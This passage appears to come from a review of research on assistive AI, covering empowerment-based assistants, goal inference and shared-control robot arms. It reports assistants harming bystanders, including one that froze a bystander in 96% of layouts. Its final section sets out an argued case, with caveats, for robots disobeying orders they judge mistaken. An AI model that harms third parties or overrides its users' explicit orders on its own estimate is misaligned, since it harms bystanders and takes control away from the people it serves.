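In a later test with people, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) studied a coding assistant rather than a robot. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a language model to complete a program only as far as the next text was predictable, then stop and let the programmer decide how to continue. This resembles the cooking robot that does the steps many recipes share. Of 18 programmers, 14 preferred it to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with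 6.2% from the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, so some of the preference may have been for brevity. Acceptance rates don't show whether people finished sooner.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that clears one person's path may block someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander on a grid of 25 cells. The assistants were trained either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if the assistant left them with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 random layouts per row.

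| What the assistant could do | Increases user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so assistants that helped bystanders about as often as they hurt them could produce a rate near 50%. Most of the table is therefore less alarming than it looks, but the 96% rate is much harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to prevent it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed the bystander moved at random.

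Assistants sometimes did obvious harm even when they couldn't freeze anyone. One moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander walled into a corner because the user never needed to go there. A robot at a shared bench could similarly clear one worker's space by piling the parts in front of a colleague.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant also had to know what actions the bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a busy room.

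Adding up empowerment allows one person's large gain to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that penalises inequality. They first calculate each person's power from their chance of attaining each possible goal, discounted for delay:

power = log₂ of the sum over goals of (chance of attaining the goal)²

Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of 16 goals has 4 bits, as in the example with the door. But unlike channel capacity, this measure allows for human mistakes. A panel of 64 unlabelled switches, each with a different effect, gives a person 6 bits of empowerment even if they don't know which switch does what, but their power in Heitzig and Potham's sense would be much lower.

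When the inequality setting is 1, the group's score is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over everyone. Two people with 3 bits of power each have a group score of 2. If a robot moves 2 bits from one to the other, they have 1 and 5 bits, so the total is still 6 but the score falls to 0.91. The robot doesn't have to estimate anyone's actual goal, but it needs a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have. The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

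### The case for inferring the goal

Extra options help a person who is stuck much more than one who has a lot of work to do. In the building game that Laidlaw and colleagues made from *Minecraft*, a person has unlimited blocks and can already put them almost anywhere, so an assistant has to place the right blocks itself to save the person much effort.

Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to list. *AssistanceZero* instead trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A planner uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and choose the assistant's actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

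The quality of the simulated person also mattered. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues matched people's pace by combining imitation with planning. Their simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and 179 with *AssistanceZero*. *AssistanceZero* built about 26% of the house.

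In the test with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with three assistants in a balanced order. They rated *AssistanceZero* 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with *AssistanceZero* than alone. When it built a wall too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the other wrong blocks.

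This is strong evidence that goal inference can work when there are far too many goals to list. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the goal, because the study didn't include a sensible assistant that worked without inference, such as one that did only the jobs nearly every house requires. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the assistant might have been less helpful to someone building a bridge.

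### Robot arms that share control

Studies with physical arms support inference too, as long as the robot considers the right goals. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people move objects on a table with a joystick-controlled arm. The arm blended the person's command with its own:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

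The weight α rose with the robot's confidence in its guess about the goal, but was capped at 0.8 so the person could always correct the robot. One version had a fixed list of objects the person might want, and another found the objects with a camera on its wrist. The camera version performed about as well as the version with a correct list, and required less time and effort than the joystick alone. A wrong or incomplete list hindered and frustrated people. The camera solved only part of the problem, because both versions were given the places where the objects could go.

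A camera can show that someone has picked up a sponge but not why. In Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, such as putting food in the oven once the person has opened it. If the person's commands fit none of the proposals, the robot returns full control to the person. Twelve people spent less time steering the robot arm with this system than with existing methods, and were more satisfied. In another test of shared control, *Assistron* (2026), people rearranging objects had to give joystick or voice commands only 56.5% of the time. However, steering time measures effort, and a robot could reduce it while still making mistakes that the person has to correct.

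### When a robot should disobey

A robot that infers what people want will sometimes receive an order that conflicts with its estimate. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person values. They define the "autonomy advantage" as:

advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

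Their argument that this can't be negative for an ideal robot is short:

1. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of what the person values.
2. It calculates the expected value of every available action, using all the orders so far.
3. It takes the best one. The ordered action is among the choices, so on average the robot can't do worse than by obeying.

The advantage is zero only if the person always orders the best action. Otherwise, the robot gains an advantage by sometimes disobeying. This advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, although the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

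Suppose someone always wants coffee but mistakenly orders tea 20% of the time. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that has learned their preference always brings coffee, so it is right every time.

Now suppose the person orders tea on purpose in the evenings because coffee keeps them awake. The inferring robot's model doesn't include the time of day, so the robot still treats tea orders as slips and brings coffee. Although the orders are the same as before, the inferring robot is now right only 80% of the time, while the obedient robot is always right. This reverses the inferring robot's earlier 20-point advantage.

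The proof fails here because it assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. It also assumes that their preferences stay fixed, that the robot knows how error-prone they are, and that each decision is independent of the next. The calculation leaves out whether people would change their orders in response to a robot overruling them, and how they feel about being overruled. It therefore underestimates the loss to a person who resents getting coffee after asking for tea.

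In simulations with 10 relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of them could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features did better than an obedient one, and disobeyed less than it would have with the correct model. They recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few, and designing the robot to err on the side of obedience while its model may be wrong.

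They also propose a check that serves a similar purpose to model confidence. The robot obeys its first several orders and tests whether any preference in its model could explain each one. If the model assumes that people want either more coffee or less, for example, no preference in it can explain an order for a medium cup, because a small or large one would always be better. If such orders are common, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

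In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen the results of those with complete models. But it wouldn't catch the mistake about evening tea, because a liking for tea fully explains any single order for it. The robot would need some other clue, such as the person sending the coffee back.
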